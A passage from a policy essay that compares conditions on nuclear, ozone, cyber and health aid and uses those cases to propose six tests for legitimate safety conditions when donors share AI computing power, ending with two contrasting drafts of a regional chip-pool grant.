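Iran called these decisions political, but the Security Council ordered the restriction after a formal finding and exempted projects such as cancer treatment. The restriction ended in January 2016 under the Iran nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process for restoring it in August 2025, and it took effect again a month later, though Iran, Russia and China reject its return as invalid.

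Syria asked the IAEA for help before the agency had made any finding against it. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the United States said was a nearly finished reactor. A year later Syria asked the agency to help with a feasibility study for a nuclear power station. The United States, Canada and Australia objected. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, answered that the agency could not refuse a member because of an unproven accusation, and reminded them of the false claims about Iraq's weapons. The agency's Board approved the $350,000 project in November 2008. In June 2011 the Board concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

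Although ElBaradei's critics were right about Syria, he was right that an accusation alone should not bring a penalty, because that would let accusers decide who is penalized.

The mistake also did little harm, since nobody can learn to build a bomb from a feasibility study. If the item had been a copy of a powerful hacking model, a finding three years later would have come far too late, and the safeguard would have had to work before the transfer.

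Donors dislike the rule too. In 2009, American auditors complained that the agency had given about $55 million in technical help between 1997 and 2007 to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all of which the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, thin the ozone layer wherever people release them. Rich countries had produced most of the emissions by 1987, when governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten to fifteen extra years, depending on the chemical, according to *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change*. The Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade in these chemicals with them.

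China and India stayed out anyway, because they wanted the countries that had caused the problem to pay for the solution. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund. Under UNEP's *Article 10*, part of the amended treaty, the fund "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance, and contributions must come on top of other aid. An incremental cost is the extra expense that a rule causes. If a refrigerator factory had to spend $500,000 on new equipment to stop using CFCs, and the replacement chemical added $50,000 a year to its costs for two years, the fund would pay $600,000. It would not pay for a bigger factory.

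The United States had resisted the fund, fearing that it would face similar bills for climate change. The amended preamble, which UNEP publishes, helped to mark ozone as a special case by stressing that the sum needed was "predictable" and could make a substantial difference. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) proposed a three-year interim fund starting in January 1991. The parties gave it $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

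Under Article 5(5), the treaty's most unusual provision, developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology. If the money or technology falls short, a developing country can notify the treaty's secretariat that it can't comply despite taking all practicable steps. The other parties must then consider what to do, and until they meet, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against that country over the matter. Ordinary aid conditions let the donor stop paying when the recipient fails to perform, but Article 5 also gives the recipient a recognised excuse when the donor fails to pay.

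Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the executive committee that runs the Multilateral Fund. The committee normally decides by consensus. If it has to vote, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of each group. If all 14 members vote, that means at least ten votes, including four from each group. Donors therefore can't set a term that most of the developing members oppose.

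That hasn't made the fund lenient. Under its multi-year agreements it releases money in instalments, after independent checks confirm that a country has cut its use, and it deducts a set amount for each tonne over the limit. This closely resembles the tranches of an adjustment loan, but the indicator is a physical quantity and recipients helped to write the rules. A separate Implementation Committee of ten countries, two from each region, examines suspected breaches and reports to all the parties. Victor's 1996 study assessed the early years of this procedure, when the hardest cases came from the former Soviet bloc, not from the developing world. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline, the parties tied its international funding to its reporting and progress.

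Every UN member has since joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has stopped making nearly all of the chemicals it originally covered. This was easier partly because a few companies made most CFCs and soon had substitutes to sell. Violations can also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed from atmospheric measurements that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and the following year a team traced much of the increase to eastern China. No comparable measurement exists for detecting someone fine-tuning a model on a rented server.

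### Cyber security

The UN's cyber talks went furthest towards ruling out conditions. From 2019 to 2021 an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which any UN member could join, negotiated how states should behave online. Paragraph 56 of its final report (Digital Watch, *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report*) sets out principles for capacity-building. Help should be "demand-driven", meet needs that the country itself identifies, and fully recognise national ownership. Chatham House (2024), a British think tank, counts ten principles, one of which is that activities should be "evidence-based, politically neutral, transparent, accountable, and without conditions".

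Later UN texts have kept the principle, though not always the words. A smaller group of government experts described capacity-building in its own 2021 report as voluntary, politically neutral, mutually beneficial and reciprocal, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security Capacity building* (2026). That list has no equivalent of "without conditions". Chatham House notes that in 2023 a second working group recommended voluntary checklists to help states apply the 2021 principles. That group's final report, UN OEWG (2025), reaffirmed the first working group's 2021 report as a whole, so "without conditions" remains agreed UN language on cyber assistance.

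It applies only to donors, who decide how far to follow it because no body judges whether they comply. The negotiators also did not define what counts as a condition, and donors can still favour countries whose policies they like. The Council of Europe, for example, gives priority in its cybercrime training to countries that have joined its cybercrime convention or asked to join.

The UN expects countries that receive help to take precautions, but it doesn't make the help conditional on them. All members have endorsed eleven voluntary norms, one of which is that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for cyberattacks. The norms apply to the United States as much as to Malawi. UNIDIR also quotes an earlier UN acknowledgement that developing countries may be unable to carry out such measures "until they acquire adequate capacity". Article 5(5) of the Montreal Protocol follows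 the same reasoning, but has a fund to support it.

Recipients have welcomed the principles. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025* records general agreement that capacity-building should be nationally owned and politically neutral, with paragraph 56 as the guide, and Malawi stressed developing countries' role in identifying their own needs. Some recipients wanted more, and Digital Watch's *Capacity-building* (2021) reports that Iran asked for non-discriminatory access to security technology. Unconditional training doesn't address that complaint, which is about gatekeeping.

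A principle that places no burden on recipients is easy to agree to. Most cyber assistance has also been fairly harmless, such as training courses and help with writing a national strategy. Lending a powerful hacking model to a national response team would also be cyber capacity-building, and a donor that asked for usage logs would, on a literal reading, break the 2021 principles. The negotiators probably had political demands in mind, but a government that disliked the logs could quote the text.

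### Disease outbreaks and the American health agreements

In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, and in September it published an "America First Global Health Strategy". It now negotiates a separate five-year agreement with each country. The central aim is a transition to "long-term country ownership", in which American money declines while the partner government spends more, according to *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026), a tracker by the American health-policy organisation KFF. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists 36 countries that had signed by 8 October 2026, including Kenya and Vietnam. The agreements were worth about $20 billion by July, according to *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), an article from China's state news agency.

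The administration has a good argument about cross-border harm. When Zambia signed, the senior American diplomat there said that "infectious diseases know no borders" and that early detection protects Americans and Zambians alike. That is a good reason to fund laboratories and surveillance, but a weaker reason for the terms on specimens.

The United States drafted those terms as a template, the *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), with a blank for the country's name. A country that signs consents to American officials passing its specimens and data to up to ten American organisations that could develop tests or treatments. Syam and Munoz Tellez (2025), in *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs*, a South Centre policy brief, found that for 25 years countries would have to share specimens and genetic sequences within five days of detecting a pathogen.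 They found no American commitment to supply vaccines or treatments in an outbreak.

The United States would "prioritize" a country's requests for a product that came mainly from that country's specimens, but only after meeting US needs and if funds allowed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026). Other governments are negotiating a multilateral system at the World Health Organization (WHO), in which countries that share pathogens would get vaccines and treatments in return. Public Citizen points out that the United States has left the WHO and isn't part of those talks, though the US template doesn't stop countries from also using existing databases.

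Human Rights Watch examined seven signed agreements. Those with Ethiopia, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda make specimen sharing a condition of continued funding. All seven let American auditors collect data at up to 4 or 5 per cent of health facilities, chosen at random, partly to check that no American money pays for abortions. A country that fails to comply could lose all its funding, which is $124 million over five years for Liberia and $1.8 billion for Nigeria. Under its agreement with the U.S. State Department, Rwanda also accepts an American drug approval as sufficient for using a product in an outbreak. That is a policy condition because it settles in advance a decision that belongs to Rwanda's regulator.

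Some governments got better terms. In Nigeria, a committee must approve each specimen, and Uganda obtained a joint review and 180 days to fix problems before any cut. The U.S. State Department's *Malawi Health and Medical Cooperation Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2026) requires written notice to Malawi when an American organisation receives a specimen, a duty missing from the template.

The State Department posted five agreements in March 2026 and removed them days later, and Public Citizen has sued for the records. The United States had endorsed a promise made at Accra in 2008 to publish all conditions linked to payments.

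### Who refused and who went to court

Kenya signed first, on 4 December 2025. The United States promised about $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya about $850 million. Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that Kenya didn't sign a specimen agreement, and said it would share outbreak data on request if its regulators approved and the data concerned American-funded work. Kenya did sign a seven-year health data agreement, which People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement* describes as subject to Kenyan data protection law.

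These limits did not satisfy the deal's critics in Kenya. The activist Okiya Omtatah and the Katiba Institute, a constitutional law group, argued that it threatened privacy and bypassed parliament. The High Court suspended it on 19 December. The Court of Appeal lifted the order in May 2026 and gave its reasons in October. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the judges thought stopping the programme would endanger patients who needed treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and that some might die. They did not rule on whether the deal was constitutional. The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026) reports that the American envoy was still defending the deal in late November, saying that the patient data was anonymised.

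The judges let the deal go ahead because patients depended on the drugs, which shows how hard such a deal is to refuse. Munga and Mosero (2026), in *Kenya’s Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, argue that American agreements will last only if they take account of national data protection laws.

Zambia held out for ten months before signing a health deal with the United States. A leaked draft would have committed it to supplying information on dangerous pathogens for 25 years and data for ten, in return for five years of funding, according to Health Policy Watch's *Zambia and Zimbabwe Back Away From Prescriptive US Health Deals*. Human Rights Watch found that the draft also made the health money depend on a separate, secret agreement, which reportedly required reforms to Zambia's mining sector. A leaked State Department memo recommended "demonstrating willingness to publicly take support away from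 Zambia on a massive scale". The United States had been paying for 84 per cent of Zambia's HIV programme, according to Cullinan's *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement* (2026).

On 8 October 2026 Zambia signed a version of the health financing pact without the specimen and patient-data clauses. *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) puts the American share at $1.52 billion, up from $1.01 billion in the leaked draft. The two governments are still negotiating over minerals in separate talks.

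Zimbabwe refused the American health offer and lost the money. It had called the $367 million offer "clearly lopsided", according to Nyirandutiye's *The challenge and opportunity of America First's new health deals* (2026). Its spokesman objected that Zimbabwe would hand over biological resources and data with no guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines, while Washington offered no outbreak data of its own. American funding was to end at the end of September 2026. The American ambassador said "we respect Zimbabwe's sovereign decision" and that more than 95 per cent of people with HIV there were receiving treatment, according to ZimLive's *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU* (2026). Measured against the two decades of American health support Zimbabwe had received, the proposal was a threat in Nozick's sense, and the United States carried it out.

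Ghana turned down its offer from the United States in April. The Xinhua article reports that the deal would have run for five years but required 25 years of citizens' health records. The head of Ghana's data protection commission said the deal would have let ten American entities see the data without asking Ghana first. In *US engaging Ghana to review rejected health compact agreement* (2026), President John Mahama said that by October the Americans had offered to change or remove the terms Ghana disliked. *Gov't reviews revised US health financing proposal after initial rejection* (2026) quotes the health minister as wanting "partnership with respect and dignity".

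The Chinese agency has an interest in reporting African complaints about Washington, and ministers have reason to sound aggrieved during a negotiation. But Kenya and Zambia had the specimen terms removed from their agreements, which is better evidence of what they wanted than any speech.

### What recipients accepted and what they resented

| | Nuclear | Ozone | Cyber | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
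| Who wrote the terms | 81 states, from a draft by twelve | The parties together, in 1990 | All UN members, by consensus | The United States, with changes for some countries |
| Whom they bind | Aided projects; under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all nuclear material in states without weapons | Everyone, with rich countries cutting first | Donors, voluntarily | Mostly the recipient |
| Who judges | IAEA inspectors and Board, then the Security Council | A committee of ten countries, then all parties | Nobody | Mostly the United States |
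| Who pays | All IAEA members, rich ones most | Rich countries | Donors | Both, with the recipient's share rising |
| How recipients received them | Nearly all joined; lasting resentment of the weapon states' exemption | All joined, China and India once there was a fund | Welcomed them | 36 signed; two refused, one removed terms, one went to court |

Governments mostly resented terms that gave the donor something valuable without a matching duty, or left it free to do what it forbade others. They put up with intrusive checks when the donor accepted limits too or paid for compliance, and when they had a real say in the rules. Cost doesn't explain this pattern. The ozone treaty made factories replace their equipment, and Zambia agreed to spend another $975 million on health and to take over paying for workers and medicines that the United States had been funding. Zambia's ministers objected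 instead to the clauses on specimens and patient data, which would have cost the treasury almost nothing.

The four cases can't show which of these features matters most. Negotiators in London settled the fund, the equal seats and Article 5(5) as one package, so nobody can tell whether China and India joined for the money or for the votes. The health agreements lack nearly all of these features at once, and they are barely a year old and the work of one administration. Donors have hardly had to apply the cyber principles to help that was dangerous in itself. In all four cases the donors were governments or bodies that governments control, whereas private companies own most of the AI models a donor might want to share.

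## What would make a safety condition legitimate

Governments let IAEA inspectors count their fuel rods but balked at sending specimens to American laboratories. A donor can use that record to guess which terms recipients will accept, but not to determine which terms it has a right to set. People use "legitimate" in both senses, and arguments about aid often make no progress because one side means acceptance and the other means rights.

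### Rights and acceptance

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and attaching costs to breaking them or benefits to keeping them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right. Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies like the World Trade Organization, but a donor that gives computing power only to governments that follow a safety rule is also ruling by their definition, because it attaches a benefit to compliance. The donor therefore needs the right to rule for its condition to be legitimate in the normative sense.

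A donor can have the right to impose a safety condition even if people in the recipient country don't believe it does. Suppose a donor lends an AI model capable of hacking to a national cyber response team, on the condition that only named staff use it. Neighbouring countries helped to write the condition, the donor's own agencies follow it, and an independent panel hears complaints. An opposition newspaper still calls it digital colonialism, and the minister, facing an election, agrees. Iran likewise called the UN Security Council's limits on nuclear assistance to Iran political, though they followed a formal finding.

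The problem is harder to notice when a government accepts a condition that the donor has no right to impose. For example, a donor might ask the operators of a shared chip pool to record who every user is and what they do, and to pass the records to the host government. A government that wants to know what its journalists are working on would gladly agree. Donors usually consult officials, so the donor would report that the condition was well received without having asked the journalists. But it has no right to help a government spy on its citizens.

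Buchanan and Keohane conclude that the consent of states isn't enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments don't represent their people, and strong states can make refusal so harmful to a weak state that its consent is hardly voluntary. For the same reason, the signatures of 36 governments on the American health agreements are weak evidence that the agreements are legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane look instead for the continuing consent of democratic states, and add other conditions. The institution must respect basic human rights, its conduct should roughly match the goals and procedures it announces, and no feasible alternative should do clearly better. Outsiders also need enough information to check all this and press for changes.

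The more of these standards an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to rule, but it doesn't have to meet them all perfectly. It is sensible to judge a safety condition the same way, because a donor whose condition falls short in one respect can see what it has to make up for elsewhere.

### Six tests

The agreements and cases in earlier sections suggest six tests for a safety condition.

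| Test | What it requires | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The term comes from the recipient's own strategy, or both sides agreed on it | Paragraph 16 of the Paris Declaration, and the Accra Agenda |
| Target | The term deals with harm that the thing transferred could do | The IAEA's safeguards, and Nyerere's line between protecting money and running a country |
| Reciprocity | Providers accept the same duty for the same capability | Bhabha's objection to nuclear safeguards, and the ozone treaty |
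| Judgement | Recipients help decide whether someone has broken the term, and can appeal | The Multilateral Fund's equal seats for developing countries |
| Cost | The donor pays the extra cost of complying | The ozone treaty's Article 10 |
| Review | The term is public, has an end date and can be reopened by either side | Accra's promise to publish conditions, and the signs of gatekeeping |

Most of these criteria have a counterpart in Buchanan and Keohane's standard. Origin is a form of consent, and judgement and review let people contest a rule. Cost has no counterpart there and rests on fairness, because the governments that would have to hire the inspectors did almost nothing to create the danger.

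Each test has a serious objection. An agreement between donor and recipient leaves out the people the term is supposed to protect. The hospital in Lima that might lose its records is not represented at a meeting in Accra, and two eager parties can settle on something too weak, as Canada and India did over a research reactor in the 1950s. The best remedy is for a wider group to agree on the standard first. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Trinidad-based Caribbean Telecommunications Union wants a regional framework for developing and using AI responsibly. If its members adopted one with rules on shared computing, a donor could draw its terms from it. Peru would still have no say, but more than two parties would have agreed to the rules.

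The target test can leave gaps. A university barred from doing something on donated chips can still do it on its own chips, and a government can use one reactor peacefully while making bomb material in another. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with the second case, but states accepted that wider duty by joining the treaty, not through a supplier's contract for one reactor. A donor's belief that the dangerous work will move elsewhere is a better argument for a regional or global rule than for writing a national law into a grant for chips.

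A careless donor may still be right about the danger, which is a philosophical problem for reciprocity. There is also a practical problem, because an aid ministry usually can't give orders to the companies that build AI models. According to a United Nations transcript of the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, one of the co-chairs said that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those everywhere else 13. So the duty has to reach companies in the United States and China, and a Dutch or Kenyan official has little power over them. But a donor can choose to buy only from companies that accept the terms the recipient has to accept.

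Critics of shared judging object that the accused shouldn't help judge the case. Some of the evidence will also be secret. If an intelligence agency learns that thieves have got into a data centre, it may refuse to explain how it knows, and a panel can't weigh evidence it can't see. This is a real limit, but ElBaradei still seems right, as he argued over Syria, that an accusation nobody may examine shouldn't bring a lasting penalty. It could justify a short one. The Geneva co-chair, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argued that the world doesn't need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented". If everyone used the same checks, fewer disputes would depend on whose word to trust.

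The donor should pay for the safeguards it requires, because it is bringing in the dangerous technology and the country wouldn't otherwise need them. If the country had built the technology itself, it could fairly be expected to protect its neighbours without payment, just as drivers are expected to stop at red lights. Recipients may still overstate their costs. The Multilateral Fund dealt with that by checking the costs and paying only the extra expense that the rule caused.

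Publishing a term can help attackers, and developers will say that their contracts are confidential. Donors can mostly avoid both problems by publishing the duty ("the operator checks users' identities") and withholding the details of how the operator does it. End dates are a harder problem, because if a safeguard expires after two years while the chips are still running in the recipient's data centre, the donor has to negotiate a new one with very little left to offer.

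### Too slow, and too generous

A donor might reply that this process would take too long, given the danger. The ozone treaty's parties took three years after the treaty to create the fund. In a video message to a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that in some ways AI was "moving faster than the speed of safety". A model may be out of date before the committee meant to supervise it can start work.

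The tests apply to what a donor asks for in return once it has decided to give. They don't require it to give, so a donor that spots a new danger can hold back the transfer while the two sides talk. They also allow a donor to act first and argue later. Police can arrest a suspect before taking the case to a judge, and a cloud service operator can likewise suspend an account if someone reviews the suspension within days.

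Imposing terms is slow too. Kenya's courts delayed its health agreement with the United States for months, and Zambia held out for ten months. A donor that started with a text both parliaments could accept might have finished sooner. A region that negotiates standard terms once doesn't have to renegotiate them for every grant.

The reply still holds only when the recipient already has the chips or weights and a danger appears that the agreed terms don't cover. The donor may then not have time to consult. Its only good protection is not to hand over anything it might urgently need to take back.

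The other reply is that donors won't share control, however good the arguments for it, and there is plenty of evidence for this. Donors met only one of their 13 aid targets for 2010, and the United States wrote its own template for outbreak specimens. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, divides its 24 board seats equally between developed and developing countries, but in early 2025 the United States cancelled $4 billion it had promised the fund.

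Donors have shared control, though, when they wanted something that recipients could refuse. The United States gave way on the ozone fund to bring in China and India. Donors also finance the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, where they hold half of the board's 20 votes, and recipient countries and civil society hold the other half. If the board can't reach consensus, a proposal needs two-thirds of each half to pass. Donors pledged the Global Fund $15.7 billion in 2022 and $11.3 billion in 2025, so equal votes evidently don't stop them from contributing.

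How much this helps with AI depends on the country. China and India had bargaining power because they were about to make many refrigerators. A country with no AI strategy and no data centre can't threaten to train a dangerous model, so it has much less to bargain with than India or Brazil, and would do better to negotiate in a bloc. If donors still refuse, their refusal doesn't make the tests wrong, but they will have only a weak right to set their terms and should expect recipients to notice.

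### What people proposed at Bridgetown

Several of these ideas came up in rougher form at the Special Summit on AI Safety, a non-binding meeting that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The organisers expected about 150 participants, some online, including ministers from Norway and Finland and a senior American diplomat. According to Global Issues, they planned no negotiated outcome and left out military uses of AI.

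Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. The Call urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI, and asked for stronger institutions to deal with AI risks, particularly in the South. As Xinhua describes it, the Call places demands only on those with money, not on recipients, which will make it popular. But the pools will need rules, and the donors' lawyers will write them if the participants don't.

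UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report, says he wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these into practice. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes agreement on safety measures, testing and basic oversight as a possible starting point.

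Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy, had said before the summit, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres likewise said national approaches could differ as long as countries used comparable evaluations and common terms and learned from serious incidents. This approach does well on origin, because each government would decide what to adopt. It also does well on target and reciprocity, because the oversight would cover the advanced models, most of which American and Chinese companies build. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that accountability "must also reach the companies that build these systems". He compared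 AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he thinks people trust because governments held the makers to account.

A voluntary framework can become a requirement, however. If a country copies it into its national strategy, a donor may draw conditions from that strategy under the Paris rules, and the country may then have to follow what Gill called "not regulation" to get a data centre. That isn't necessarily bad, and a donor quoting a text that the whole UN discussed is in a much better position than one quoting its own consultants. But governments may regret treating the drafting as harmless because the result is voluntary. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to finish the work.

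He also claimed that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, this is about half right. Representation counts for a lot when, as Guterres noted, 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. But they wouldn't consider a seat for every government sufficient, because many governments are dictatorships and a body must also do its job well. Guterres conceded in Bridgetown that the UN, like other post-war bodies, isn't ready for the power now passing to companies, according to allAfrica. Some critics also want much more than seats for southern countries. In a joint statement published by the Association for Progressive Communications, civil-society coalitions asked the Geneva dialogue for "a Global South-led AI paradigm".

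### Terms for the suppliers

Two leaders at Bridgetown wanted to put conditions on those who sell AI. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they get access to markets. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a declaration from a meeting that Macron hosted on 9 November. The Dutch government publishes it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), but it is unrelated to the 2005 Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness.

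The Paris Call commits developers of frontier models to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. Governments recognise the need to clarify who is responsible when large-scale damage crosses borders. The first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the governments of France, Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. By the Bridgetown summit, Macron counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders.

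The declaration has large gaps. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the day after the meeting, although the American Treasury Secretary took part. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Macron's proposal partly addresses this, since a company that ignores a declaration might still act to avoid losing the French market.

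France clearly has a right to regulate what companies sell there, and donors never promised country ownership to companies like Google, so the origin test matters less here than it does for a grant. The Paris Call's duties for developers apply to frontier models, and a market condition limited to those models would hardly affect the Global South. But if officials applied the condition to everyone selling AI in Europe, the developers of N-ATLAS, Nigeria's open language model, would have to sign a text they probably had no part in writing. Duties meant for OpenAI would then keep a competitor with far fewer staff out of the European market.

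Threatening to withhold market access also works only for a big market. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and its prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked for something a small buyer could put in a contract. When an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it had to be "a condition of the sale" that a buyer can say "that's it. No more". She also agreed that the company should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

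Part of this requires little of the supplier. A ministry that reaches a model through an API can stop sending requests whenever it likes, as long as the contract doesn't charge it for leaving and it can get its data back. Harm from outside the ministry's contract is harder to stop. If someone in another country uses an AI agent to attack a Barbadian bank, closing the ministry's account won't stop the agent. Mottley would need the developer to block the agent, or stop serving Barbadian addresses, when her government asks.

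A government's power to have a model switched off across the country is easy to misuse. It might do so in the week before an election, when journalists and the opposition are using the model to check official figures. A fair condition would let the government switch off the model in its own contracts without restriction, but would require a court order or a short time limit for any wider shutdown.

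The Paris Call leaves the power to shut off an AI system with the developer. Washington in effect had that power too in June 2026, when ministries abroad lost access to two Anthropic models for 19 days. Mottley wants buyers to have it as well. She could also reasonably ask that buyers get notice before anyone else uses it.

| Test | Guterres's framework | Macron's market condition | Mottley's condition of sale |
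|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Each country decides what to adopt | Set by the market's own government | Agreed in the contract |
| Target | Risks from AI models, especially advanced ones | Risks from frontier models, if it stays that narrow | The model sold, though her wider worry is agents run from abroad |
| Reciprocity | Covers developers | Covers foreign and domestic suppliers, if France applies it evenly | Gives the buyer a power that the supplier already has |
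| Judgement | Independent oversight, by a body not yet named | National authorities and outside evaluators, with no stated appeal | The buyer alone, which is fair for its own account |
| Cost | Support for every country, with no budget yet | The companies | The supplier, though it may raise the price |
| Review | Open until governments write it | Public, with no end date | Up to the contract |

### The Global Fund for AI

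Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which could one day pay for the regional pools. If it did, its board would be the most important place to settle safety terms. The idea goes back to the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts Guterres appointed, which recommended a global fund for AI in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The fund would have "an independent governance structure" and take money and contributions in kind from public and private sources. The group did not settle who would sit on the board or how it would vote.

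If the fund's votes followed contributions, as they largely do at the World Bank, where the United States has about 16 per cent of the votes in the main lending arm, a few rich governments would write the terms. If the fund copied the AIDS fund, recipients could block a term that most of them opposed. Contributions in kind raise another problem. If a company gave the fund $50 million of cloud time, every university that used it would have to accept the company's terms of service, which the company can change when it likes, even if the board imposed no conditions of its own. To avoid this, the fund would have to negotiate one contract on behalf of all its users before accepting the gift.

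For now this is hypothetical. At Bridgetown the fund was still a proposal, with no board and, as far as public reports show, no money towards the opening budget the UN had suggested. The UN's network for AI capacity-building is further along. Its 27 centres of excellence, in five regions, can train people to evaluate models but can't buy them 2,000 chips.

### One grant, drafted twice

Suppose, then, that a donor agency offers four neighbouring countries a regional chip pool like the one in the earlier example. It will spend $60 million on 2,000 chips, and a network of the four countries' universities, the Operator, will run them. The agency is worried about misuse, and its lawyers send this first draft:

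1. The Governments shall ensure that no one in their territories uses artificial intelligence in a way that creates a catastrophic risk.
2. No one shall train a model on the Facility with more than 10^21 operations without the Donor's written approval.
3. Within twelve months the Governments shall join the Frontier Safety Coalition and bring their laws into line with its standards, as amended from time to time.
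4. The Operator shall give the Donor and the Governments access to all records of use.
5. The Donor may suspend the Facility at any time if it considers that a Government has failed to comply.
6. The Governments shall bear the costs of compliance.
7. This agreement is confidential and applies for the life of the Facility.

The draft fails every test. None of it comes from the four governments, and clauses 1 and 3 cover much more than the chips. The donor promises nothing about its own laboratories, decides every dispute, makes the recipients pay, and keeps the terms secret permanently.

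These conditions wouldn't make anyone much safer. The whole pool can perform 10^21 operations in about 21 minutes, so clause 2 would make a team training a crop-disease model ask a foreign government for permission, while someone fine-tuning a downloaded model to break into computers could stay far below the limit. Clause 4 would give four governments a list of what their citizens are working on. Clause 5 is partly a bluff, because the donor can't switch off chips in someone else's building unless it has built in a way to do so. If it has, using it would shut down every innocent project in four countries to punish one offender.

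After some months of argument the two sides produce another text:

1. These terms carry out the section on shared computing in the Regional AI Framework that the four Governments adopted. They apply to a Government only if it agrees to them. The Donor shall pay for the health and language projects in Annex A whether or not a Government agrees.
2. These terms cover only the Facility's chips and the model weights stored there. The Operator shall check the identity of every user. It shall review any training run of more than 10^24 operations, and any job that the rules in Annex B flag as likely to help an attack on computer systems or the making of biological or chemical weapons. It shall show users' records to no government, except in a case that the Committee is deciding, and then only to the Committee's members.
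3. The Donor shall apply the same checks to comparable computing that it owns or pays for at home, and shall buy chips and cloud time for the Facility only from companies that apply them to their own customers. If it stops doing so, any Government may call a review under clause 6.
4. A Committee shall decide whether a user has broken these terms. The Governments shall choose three members and the Donor three, and together they shall choose a seventh from a country that is not a party. A decision needs five votes. The Operator shall suspend a user's account at once if any member asks, but the suspension ends after 14 days unless the Committee confirms it. No member may ask twice on the same evidence. A user may appeal to an arbitrator whom both sides have approved. The Donor may not suspend the Facility as a whole.
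5. The Donor shall pay the extra cost of these terms, in advance each year and on top of the grant. A Government is not in breach if it fails to carry out a duty for which the Donor has not paid.
6. The parties shall publish these terms and the Committee's decisions, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. The terms end after two years unless all parties renew them. Any party may call an earlier review, which shall consider whether freely available models or chips have made a clause pointless.

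This condition passes, though some parts are stronger than others. The last sentence of clause 1 is the main reason it passes on origin, but the clause would count for much less if the donor's own consultants had written the Regional AI Framework. A government can strike out the safety terms and lose only the chips, which are the dangerous part of the offer, while its clinics keep their software.

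Clause 4 addresses the worry about speed by letting any one member, including one from a donor, stop a suspicious job the same afternoon. The voting rule stops either side from settling a case alone, because a decision takes five votes and a side's three members have only four even if the outsider joins them. The outsider, the seventh member, also represents the countries that might be harmed, though one person has to represent all of them.

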